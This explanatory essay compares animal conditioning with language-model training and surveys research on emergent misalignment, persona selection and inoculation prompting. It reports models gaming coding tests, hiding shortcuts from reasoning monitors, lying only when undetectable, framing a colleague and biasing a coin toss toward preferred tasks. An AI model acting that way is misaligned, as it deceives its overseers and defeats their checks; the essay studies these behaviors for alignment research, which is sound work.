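A score for a whole response doesn't show which words contributed to it or which of the model's billions of weights should change. Animals have both problems too, since a reward often comes well after the act that produced it, and the brain somehow has to adjust the right connections. Language model training has an exact method for dividing credit among weights but only rough ones for dividing it among words, so whether it looks more precise than conditioning depends on which problem we consider.

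### Delay and the clicker

Thorndike found that animals learn almost nothing from a shock that comes ten seconds after a mistake. Dog trainers get around such delays with a clicker. Once the dog has learned that a click means a treat is coming, the trainer can click the moment the dog does the right thing and give the treat a few seconds later. The neuroscientist who compared RLHF with rat training uses beeps in the same way and finds that the food can be unpredictable as long as the beeps are reliable.

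The neuroscientist suggests that raters similarly mark the point where a language model's response went wrong, instead of giving the whole response a thumbs-down. Another suggestion is to correct the model's mistakes as a trainer corrects a rat's. A rat that picks the wrong door may know that it was wrong but not what it should have done, so the trainer shows it the door that hid the food and repeats the trial. A rater could find the model's first bad step, choose a better continuation from those the model assigned high probability, and try the same prompt again.

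Brains also need some way to connect an act with a later reward. Theorists often propose an eligibility trace, a fading record in each synapse of its recent activity. When a reward arrives, the synapse changes in proportion to the reward times the remaining trace. If the trace halved every second, a reward delayed by ten seconds would have about a thousandth of the effect of an immediate one, which would explain Thorndike's result.

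A fading trace can give credit to the wrong act if the animal does something else before the reward comes. In *Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment in Neuronal Population Learning*, Friedrich, Urbanczik and Senn (2011) simulated a network of spiking neurons that made a series of choices and found out only after a delay whether each was right. Each synapse had three traces in sequence. The first recorded an incoming signal, the second whether the neuron then fired, and the third whether that firing agreed with the network's decision. Reward acted on the third trace.

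The network approached perfect performance even when it made two other decisions between a choice and its reward, though each extra decision slowed learning. Traces of the other decisions were still present when the reward came, but the reward didn't depend on those decisions, so their effects tended to cancel over many trials. This is a simulation, so it shows only how brains might solve the problem.

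### The superstitious pigeon

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner illustrated his looser idea of contingency, in which a reward only has to follow a response. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock delivered food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed clear habits. One turned counterclockwise, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when the food came, did it more often as a result, and so was more likely to be doing it when food came again. One bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after the food stopped.

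A policy gradient can pick up a habit in the same way. Suppose a learner has two acts, each with a probability of 50 percent, and gets a reward of 1 whichever it chooses. If the baseline is 0 and the learning rate is 1, the log-odds of the first act it tries rise by 0.5, so the probability of that act rises to 62 percent. If the learner repeats the act, the probability rises to 71 percent. These chance shifts cancel across many learners, so the replicator equation, which describes averages, leaves them out. But a single learner can develop a strong preference even though both acts earn the same reward. Setting the baseline to 1 prevents this, because every update is then zero.

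Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between meals. Four pigeons got food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or every 8 seconds on average, over 72 to 137 daily sessions. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. All four eventually came to peck at the wall around the food opening just before the next meal.

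On Skinner's account, whatever a bird is doing when food arrives should become more common. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the food opening, and this was also their most common behavior when food came. Then they abruptly stopped and began pecking. One bird switched in its eighth session, having never pecked in the first seven. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's account.

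Pigeons naturally peck at food, so the birds may have been responding to time as Pavlov's dogs responded to a metronome. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this explained most of their results but not all, since one bird kept its head in the opening until the schedule changed. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) also found that pigeons behaved much alike just before food, although their birds settled on a different behavior.

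Staddon and Simmelhag found that their pigeons' routine barely changed when food depended on pecking a lit key. They suggested that the contingency might mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, rather than how or how often.

A language model that adds a stock phrase to its answers might also look superstitious, like the Constitutional AI model that kept telling users they were "valued and worthy". But a phrase can become common for other reasons. The reward model may give higher scores to answers that contain it, in which case the contingency is real and the habit isn't superstitious. Or the phrase may come from pretraining, much as pecking comes naturally to a pigeon. Developers can test for the first possibility by deleting the phrase and scoring the answer again.

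### One score for two hundred tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so REINFORCE computes a separate eligibility for each token and multiplies them all by the reward minus the baseline. The first token of a long response therefore gets as much credit as the last. This is an advantage over rats, for which credit fades with delay, but the rule also gives a comma as much credit as the number that made the answer right.

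Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and at each position chooses between two options with equal probability. Only one position affects the reward, which is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, so the baseline is 0.5. After one response, REINFORCE changes the log-odds at every position by 0.25. The change is always in the right direction at the position that matters and in a random direction at the other 199. The table compares this with other ways of assigning credit, all at a learning rate of 1.

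| Method | Change at the position that matters | Typical size of change at each other position |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, one response | 0.25 | 0.25, in a random direction |
| REINFORCE, average of 100 responses | 0.25 | about 0.025, in a random direction |
| Policy gradient with a perfect value network | 0.25 | 0 |
| SFT on a supplied right answer | 0.50 | 0.50, toward the supplied token |

With 100 responses, the important position moves ten times as far as a typical other position, but the random changes at the other 199 positions together still outweigh that movement. A larger batch helps because the random part shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

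PPO's value network can remove the random part more directly, because a token gets credit when the predicted reward changes after it. In the example, a perfect network would predict 0.5 until the model reached the important position, and then 1 or 0. The prediction wouldn't change anywhere else, so the other tokens would get no credit.

In practice, developers usually also give a token some credit for later changes in the prediction, discounted by about 5 percent for each token in between. A change ten tokens later then counts for 60 percent, and one a hundred tokens later for less than 1 percent. This is an eligibility trace, and it gives PPO some of the difficulty animals have in learning from delayed rewards. Developers accept this because counting later changes makes up for some of the value network's mistakes. GRPO, which has no value network, gives every token in a response the same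 credit.

**Step-by-step rewards.** If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the seventh step, a single score for the final answer counts against all ten steps, including the six good ones before the mistake. A checker that scores each step can penalize only the seventh, much as a trainer's click marks one movement. But a model can learn to write steps that score well without helping to solve the problem.

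DPO can narrow credit to part of a response when the two responses in a pair begin with the same tokens. The gradient terms for those tokens are identical, so they cancel when DPO subtracts one response's gradient from the other's. All the credit goes to the tokens from the first difference onward, but DPO still can't separate the tokens that mattered from those that didn't.

SFT on supplied answers avoids the problem of delay because every token has its own target. It resembles the trainer who shows the rat the right door, but at every step. However, as the table shows, SFT pushes all 200 tokens toward the supplied answer, even though 199 of them make no difference to its quality. If the supplied answer had a wrong number at the position that matters, SFT would teach the wrong number just as strongly.

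### Which weights should change

Backpropagation is much more precise about weights, since it gives each one its exact share of the credit for a token.

A learner that can't compute gradients can still learn by nudging all its weights in a random direction, measuring how much its score changes, and moving along that direction in proportion to the change, or backward if the score fell. But in a network with a billion weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. At the same learning rate, one such step improves the score by about a billionth as much as a gradient step, on average.

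Williams's original version of REINFORCE falls between these two extremes. Every randomly firing unit in his networks received the same reward signal, and no error had to travel backward. The weights moved in the right direction on average, but every unit also got credit or blame for what the other units did. In RLHF, the model's only random choice is which token to write. The layers beneath that choice are deterministic, so backpropagation can divide the credit among them exactly. The remaining noise comes from sampling responses.

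Most models of learning from reward in the brain are closer to Williams's networks. In these models, many synapses receive a similar signal, often dopamine, and each combines it with local information, such as whether an input arrived and whether the neuron then fired. Standard backpropagation sends errors backward through the network using the same connection strengths as the forward signals, and nobody has found wiring in the brain that does this.

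A shared reward signal can reinforce the wrong activity in individual neurons. In the network that Friedrich and colleagues simulated, one option became more likely as more neurons fired, but the choice was partly random, so the network sometimes chose the other option even when many neurons had fired. If a reward followed, a simple rule would strengthen those neurons' firing and make the rewarded choice less likely next time. The last trace prevents this by recording whether each neuron's firing agreed with the decision. With this trace included, learning got faster as the researchers added neurons.

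Recent experiments suggest that brains may also have more specific teaching signals. In Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, mice learned to rotate a striped pattern on a screen by making a few neurons in the cortex more active and a few others less active. Because the experimenters had chosen the two groups, they knew which way each neuron's activity should change. They found signals related to reward and error in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input. The signals had opposite signs in the two groups and predicted how the neurons' activity changed during learning. A single signal sent equally to every neuron could not explain this by itself.

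A group at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre reported in 2025 that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain signals how unexpected the animal's action was, regardless of reward. This signal has the same form as the SFT update, target minus probability, but the target is the animal's own action instead of a supplied answer. It strengthens whatever the animal repeatedly does in a situation, which is close to Thorndike's law of exercise.

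These findings narrow the gap between brains and backpropagation, but they don't show that the brain computes each connection's exact share.

Exact gradients in a language model are also limited by the quality of the score. In the 200-token example, backpropagation can compute exactly how to make each token more likely, yet 199 of the 200 changes have nothing to do with the reward. More samples reduce that noise, but they don't correct a mistake in the reward model. If annotators preferred confident wrong answers, training would efficiently adjust billions of weights to produce more of them.

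### Gradients against carrots and sticks

In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that access to the weights makes AI far easier to shape than people or animals. Parents can offer role models, rewards and punishments, which Belrose and Pope describe as "poking and prodding at the human brain's learning algorithms from the outside." Developers can instead calculate the change in a network's connections that would produce the behavior they want. Pope has also pointed out that developers control all of a model's training data, decide the reward for each action, and can test the result in millions of situations.

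Their most ambitious claim is that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan. If a model were plotting to kill its developers, the circuits behind the plot would use weights that could otherwise improve its performance, so training would dismantle those circuits and reuse the weights.

This argument is strongest for circuits that are active during training. Suppose a unit outputs zero on every training example and would switch on only in a situation that training never includes. In a common type of network, the gradient for the weights feeding that unit is then exactly zero, so training on the score would not change them. Many developers also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which could gradually eliminate the unit, but this shrinks useful and harmful weights alike.

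The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of thoughts in the meantime don't necessarily erase it. So the argument about secret plans doesn't seem to hold for brains. He guesses that brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which trains a prediction of reward. He considers this method much cruder than gradient descent.

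PPO's value network also learns to predict reward, but PPO uses those predictions only to adjust the credit for each token, and backpropagation still changes the language model directly. Byrnes's objection is therefore mainly about a different kind of AI. He expects future systems to be more like brains, with separate mechanisms for expectations and desires, and to keep learning while they work. For systems trained like today's language models, he finds many of Belrose and Pope's claims plausible, but also some of the pessimistic arguments about those systems.

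Belrose answered that their case holds in a wide range of situations where developers adjust a network's weights directly instead of relying on incentives. She said it does not depend on AI resembling a language model.

Byrnes also questioned the comparison with raising children. He thinks most people turn out reasonably kind because evolution gave them social drives, and that parents' rewards and punishments contribute much less. If so, we can't learn much about how effective rewards and punishments are from how well most children turn out.

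Other critics doubt that access to a model's weights gives developers control over it. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, for example, grants that having the weights is a reason for hope, but stresses the "huge gap" between having them and understanding them. Gradient descent works without anyone understanding the network, so this objection doesn't weaken the claim that developers can train a model precisely toward a score. But understanding the network would help them notice if that training had produced something they didn't intend.

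Belrose and Pope are right that gradient access is a major difference between training a model and training a dog. In RLHF, though, developers compute the gradient of a score for behavior, and that score misses the same things a dog trainer would miss.

### What a score for behavior leaves out

Byrnes made this second point in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what can be observed, such as a model's actions or their effects on the world. RLHF fits this definition because the reward model scores only text. In practice, a penalty for lying then penalizes only the lies that the rater detects, so a model might learn either not to lie or to avoid getting caught.

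Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5, an undetected lie scores 1 and a detected lie scores −1. If raters catch 80 percent of lies, a model that always lies averages −0.6 and a model that never lies averages 0.5. A model that can tell which lies will succeed, and lies only then, averages 0.6. Reinforcement learning would favor the third model, and computing the gradient more exactly would not change that. If raters caught every lie in training, the second and third models would behave identically, so the reward couldn't distinguish them.

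Developers sometimes give a model what seems like a chance to misbehave unobserved, and penalize it if it does. Byrnes doubts that these traps would remove the motive to misbehave. He compares the model to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards gone, the prisoner will probably walk out, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail. An optimist might reply that "never break the rules" is simpler to learn than "break them only when it's safe". Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning already teaches programs such exceptions. A Pac-Man program, for example, can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

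Byrnes does not claim that today's RLHF produces models that plot against their developers. He notes that most of a language model's abilities come from pretraining and that RLHF limits how far the weights can move. He is more worried about future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. He adds that models trained on automatically checked tasks have often lied and cheated already.

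The same ambiguity exists in animal training, since a puppy that learns not to steal food while its owner is watching may still steal it when the house is empty. Developers might hope to reduce this ambiguity in a model by scoring its written reasoning, where a motive may be visible, and Google accidentally did something like this.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features of solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common during the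 run. If shortcuts increased in proportion to those features, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

The gradient worked correctly here, but the penalty depended more on the words in the reasoning than on the shortcut itself, so a model could leave out the words, avoid the penalty and still earn the shortcut's reward. In a comparable run where Google had removed the reasoning from view, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in such talk. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

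Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's alignment team, is less absolute and describes a framework for working out when developers can safely train on written reasoning without making it much harder to read.

Comparing two runs, as Google did, can show what a particular training pressure does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general method, which measures how much different pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it in several training setups, aiming to trace unwanted traits back to the pressures that produced them.

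## Does training select behaviors or rewrite representations?

Skinner saw operant conditioning as selection among the things an animal already does. If preference training works this way, a trained model gives the same kinds of responses as the original in different proportions. But training changes weights, and a language model uses the same weights to build the representations behind all its answers, so training may change those representations too. A developer who cuts a bad behavior from 30 percent of responses to 1 percent can't tell from those numbers whether the representations changed.

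There are three main possibilities:

| Hypothesis | What training changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How likely the model is to give responses it could already give | Internal features stay the same, old behavior returns easily, and side effects stay close to the trained responses |
| Rewriting | The internal features behind the responses | Features from the original model no longer explain the trained one, and old behavior is hard to recover |
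| Character selection | Which existing feature or character is active | Internal features stay the same, but unrelated behavior changes in ways that fit the character |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, show with an equation why behavior alone can't decide between them. They approximate the chance of a behavior as

P(behavior) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gain × (activity + offset)))

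where activity measures how strongly the features behind the behavior are active. With a gain of 2, an activity of 1 and an offset of 0, the chance is 88 percent. Training could cut it to 27 percent by lowering the activity to −0.5 or by lowering the offset to −1.5. It could also shift the behavior onto different features, in which case the old measure of activity would no longer mean much.

### Why one answer can't change alone

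Pure selection, in which one response to one prompt becomes more likely and nothing else changes, is impossible in a language model. SFT changes the last layer's weight for a feature by learning rate × activity × error, and every other prompt that activates the feature uses the same weight. The response's score on another prompt therefore changes by

learning rate × error × overlap

where the overlap is the sum, over all features, of the activity on the trained prompt times the activity on the other one.

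Suppose a coding question activates two features, "request for help" and "code", each with a strength of 1. A health question activates "request for help" and "health". A developer trains the model to give a careless answer to the coding question. The model starts with a 5 percent chance of giving that answer, so the error is 0.95. The careless answer's score rises by 1.9 on the coding question and by 0.95 on the health question, which was never in the training data. RLHF spreads changes in the same way, because only the error term differs.

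The change is zero only if the two prompts share no active features, and a chatbot's prompts nearly always share some. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The changes in activity on unrelated test prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the training prompts.

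Animals generalize too, so a pigeon that earns grain by pecking a yellow key will also peck an orange one, though less often. The practical question is whether training works mainly through features the model already had.

### A detour around the old behavior

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each layer contains thousands of units. One set of weights determines what triggers a unit, and another determines what the unit adds to the model's internal state. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on 561,808 comments to find the direction in that state that marks toxic text, then picked out 128 units that pushed the state in that direction. Some of these units made swear words more likely, and others made insults more likely.

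"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms" describes an experiment that used DPO to train a language model on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, and the units that promote toxic text were still there. Tiny changes across many layers added up to an offset that kept the model's internal state out of the region that activates those units.

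As a check, Lee and colleagues multiplied by ten the weights that trigger seven toxic units. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, and the model wrote as fluently as before. This is good evidence that training did not rewrite the model's representations, at least for one behavior in one small model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the reference model encourages such small, scattered changes.

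*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists other studies with similar conclusions, in which fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the model already had or acted as a thin wrapper around its existing abilities.

### Comparing SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

*Capsule Lens* (2026) notes that the debate over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do has mostly relied on measurements of behavior. More recent work compares the internals of models trained from the same starting point.

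Wang, Yang and colleagues studied repetitive text and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs, in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behavior, they found a small set of units that distinguished text with the behavior from text without it, and computed the main directions along which those units' activity varied. They then trained copies of the model to show more or less of the behavior and measured how far the directions had turned. An overlap of 1 means the directions are unchanged, and 0 means they are at right angles to the originals. The average overlap was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. Running DPO after SFT did not turn the directions back.

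They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite and that reward-based training tends to reweight. But their controlled runs used DPO, which gives no reward for anything the model writes. DPO also seems to have changed behavior much less. On one measure of sycophancy, the SFT models trained in opposite directions scored 0.89 and 0.44, while the two DPO models scored 0.37 and 0.34. DPO may have preserved the features partly because it changed behavior less. A fair test would compare models whose behavior had changed by the same amount.

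Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared SFT with actual reinforcement learning. They trained copies of two Qwen models on the same math problems, using either a teacher's worked solutions or a reward for correct final answers. Both methods improved the smaller model's math, but they had very different effects on subjects outside the training data:

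| Test (percent correct) | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Common sense | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Science | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |

One study compared the original and trained models using a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared list of features for several models and shows how much each model uses each feature. The models shared most of their features after both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. But after SFT, the trained model had many features that the original barely used, and it stopped using some of the original ones. Reinforcement learning produced few new features and mostly changed how strongly the model used the shared ones.

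Shi, Han and colleagues then looked for features that were more active in the RL model on questions it got right and the original got wrong. In the smaller model, 50 features met this test in all five general subjects. Switching them off made the RL model miss between 14 and 46 percent of these questions. Turning them up in the original model let it answer between 21 and 38 percent of them correctly. The researchers infer that the original model already had the knowledge but wasn't using it, which fits reweighting.

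The second result is weaker than it looks. If a model has picked a wrong answer from four options and switches to one of the others at random, it will be right a third of the time. The result from turning features off is more convincing.

The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning may also have little to do with reward. The SFT model imitated a teacher's writing, while the RL model trained on its own writing. Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that how much the training text differs from what the model would normally write matters more than reward.

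Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, appear to contradict the finding that DPO preserves features. They applied six methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, then tested how well a simple classifier could predict, from each model's internal activity, which of two responses an AI judge had preferred. DPO made the preferences harder to predict in two of the three models and rotated features that the original and trained models shared. PPO changed little, and GRPO made the preferences easier to predict.

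Both findings could be true if DPO changes more than PPO does but less than SFT. The two studies also measured different things: one looked at the features behind a single behavior, and the other at the features that separate good responses from bad ones. Sinha and colleagues found that the same method could have different effects on different models, so it is too early to rank the methods in general.

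*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows an 8-billion-parameter model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and reports a distinct change in its representations at each stage. The final stage also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The RL-trained model solved more problems than its predecessor in 16 attempts but fewer in 256.

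### Extinction is not erasure

Psychologists faced the same question about what happens when an animal stops responding. The Rescorla-Wagner rule implies that extinction is unlearning. If a fully trained association between a sound and food loses 30 percent of its remaining strength on each trial without food, less than a thousandth of its original strength is left after 20 trials.

But animals often start responding again after extinction. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes three ways in which this happens:

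- **Spontaneous recovery:** the response returns after time has passed. In an experiment that *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes, rats waited in their home cages for up to 14 days after extinction, and the longer they waited, the more fear they showed.
- **Reinstatement:** the response returns after the animal meets the food or shock again by itself.
- **Renewal:** the response returns when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned. In one of the first demonstrations, which *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* recounts, rats learned to fear a tone in one setting, stopped fearing it in a second, and feared it again in the first.

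The psychologist Mark Bouton explained these results by proposing that extinction creates a new memory, which competes with the old one. Operant behavior returns in similar ways. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) defines resurgence as the return of an extinguished response when rewards for the behavior that replaced it get worse.

The bypass around toxic units that Lee and colleagues found looks much like Bouton's competing memory. A model with frozen weights can't show spontaneous recovery, because nothing in it changes as time passes. But brief retraining can act like reinstatement, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 examples undid a model's alignment.

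But quick relearning doesn't prove that the old mechanism survived, because a model that has read plenty of toxic text might learn to write it quickly even if training had destroyed the original units. A useful control would be a model that had never been prone to the behavior. If the treated model learned the behavior from the same examples much faster than the control, some of the old learning must have remained.

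### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code also reduced alignment in GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

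Reweighting predicts more insecure code and perhaps worse answers to similar questions. It doesn't predict that GPT-4o would suggest robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money, as OpenAI researchers saw after training the model on bad car-maintenance advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that are rarely active and often have a recognizable meaning. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, and turned each one up or down to see its effect.

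The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better, which is strong evidence for character selection. The researchers propose that the model had learned many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that making a bad character more active was an efficient way to predict the bad advice but also brought out the rest of that character's behavior.

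Reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a "bad boy". A single score carries much less information than a written example, so it would be surprising if training had built a malicious character from scores alone.

Reward had a stronger effect on a version of o3-mini without safety training. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), safety training made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it trains on its own responses, which the operant view also predicts.

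Training the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of bad answers to 0.1 percent, and training it on 120 good health answers reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. But the model trained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code. So the narrow training seems to have had two effects: a change of character that training on any good behavior could reverse, and a coding habit that training on secure code corrected best.

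Other models show a similar pattern. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, amplified single features in four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They traced the features back to pretraining stories about villains and domination. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 41 percent after training on risky financial advice. Shifting its activations in the direction that had marked honesty before that training cut the rate to between 21 and 24 percent. The direction still worked, so training hadn't rewritten it, but the rate stayed well above 0, so something else had changed too.

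The tools used in this research may bias the results toward one hypothesis. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, so it could only describe changes in terms of features that existed before fine-tuning. Crosscoders can have the opposite bias, because their sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look unique to one model. That could inflate the number of new features found after SFT, though it wouldn't easily explain why reinforcement learning produced fewer.

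*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) also cites an argument that narrow datasets are an unrealistic substitute for full training, where developers mix in many ordinary examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that making a quarter of the health answers in a dataset wrong was enough to produce misalignment, while for code, three-quarters of the examples had to be insecure. The feature for dubious characters became more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

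### When the bad habit is cheating

In a more realistic case from Anthropic later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses in production. The models learned ways to fool the tests on coding tasks from either a prompt or synthetic documents, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the cheating. The models went on to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to coding.

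In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. One version of Olmo-7B framed a colleague in 65 percent of runs of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of Betley's questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hardly got worse when it learned to cheat from a prompt, and in another setting its overall misalignment score fell.

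This fits poorly with a simple version of character selection, in which a model that cheats becomes a villain in general. The model might instead take on a narrower character, such as someone who avoids blame. The gpt-oss models had also been through OpenAI's own alignment training, which may have made their usual character harder to change. Golechha and colleagues noticed that Olmo-32B more often cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was stronger. They suggest that this kind of cheating may be closer to memorization and so spread less. If so, a habit and a change of character can look identical on the training task and differ only on other tasks.

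### Anthropic's persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account of these results. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. Marks and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, since training should make the Assistant more like that character.

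The strictest version of this idea is that fine-tuning is "conditioning". The word has its meaning from probability theory here, which is updating on evidence, and has nothing to do with Pavlov or Skinner. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent confident that the Assistant is helpful and 1 percent that it is malicious. A helpful assistant would slip a security flaw into code 2 percent of the time, and a malicious one 60 percent of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 30. One example raises the probability of malice from 1 percent to 23 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent. (Real training takes many small steps, so this shows only the direction of the change.)

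The account explains some odd results. After training on outdated bird names, a model may state that the United States has 38 states, presumably because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The account also fits the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that advice with ethical reasons improved Claude's own conduct, since such advice reveals a lot about the adviser.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which the model is a pure simulator, goes too far. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. Claude completed the message with the result that led to its preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Its pretrained model usually gave each result about an even chance. In a pure simulator, the Assistant's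 preferences would not affect a coin toss in a user's message.

They also warn that features from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

### Inoculation prompting

If training on an answer affects the model through what the answer implies about the Assistant, changing the question should change the effect. In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behavior, such as insecure code, to the training prompt. They train on the same bad answers and remove the request after training. The model then shows much less of the behavior, and emergent misalignment largely disappears. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

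In the example with two characters, both would write insecure code perhaps 90 percent of the time if a user asked for it. Writing it on request is then no evidence of malice, so the probability that the Assistant is malicious stays at 1 percent.

Error-driven learning offers another explanation. Without the instruction, the model might give insecure code a probability of 0.02, so the SFT error is 0.98. With the instruction, the probability might be 0.90 and the error 0.10. Because changes spread to other prompts in proportion to the error, the spread would be about a tenth as large. This would be analogous to Kamin's blocking effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) similarly proposes that the instruction narrows the gap between the model's existing behavior and the behavior in the examples.

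An instruction that makes the behavior acceptable without making it more likely, perhaps because the model refuses, should still help under the character account but not under the error account. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the behavior, which favors the error account. *Inoculation Prompting* found that only instructions with a relevant meaning work, but this doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since irrelevant instructions wouldn't bring out the behavior either.

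Inoculation doesn't erase the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that it returns when a new prompt puts the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similarity between these states predicted the return better than similarity of wording did. The experiments covered only two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models and showed only a correlation. Still, the behavior's return closely resembles renewal, in which a rat's extinguished fear comes back in the original cage. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could miss the behavior.

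### Telling the hypotheses apart

Broad changes in behavior don't prove character selection, because shared weights spread any update to some extent. A better test would keep the fine-tuning identical and change which character the behavior belongs to. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining data. After later training, the assistant behaved worse if the descriptions showed bad behavior and better if they showed good behavior. *Model Spec Midtraining* similarly found that identical fine-tuning produced different values depending on which documents the model was trained on first.

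Researchers could extend Betley's experiment by first training a model on stories in which kind, careful programmers plant security flaws to teach their students. Character selection predicts that training on insecure code would then cause much less misalignment. If misalignment spreads only because prompts share features, the stories should make little difference.

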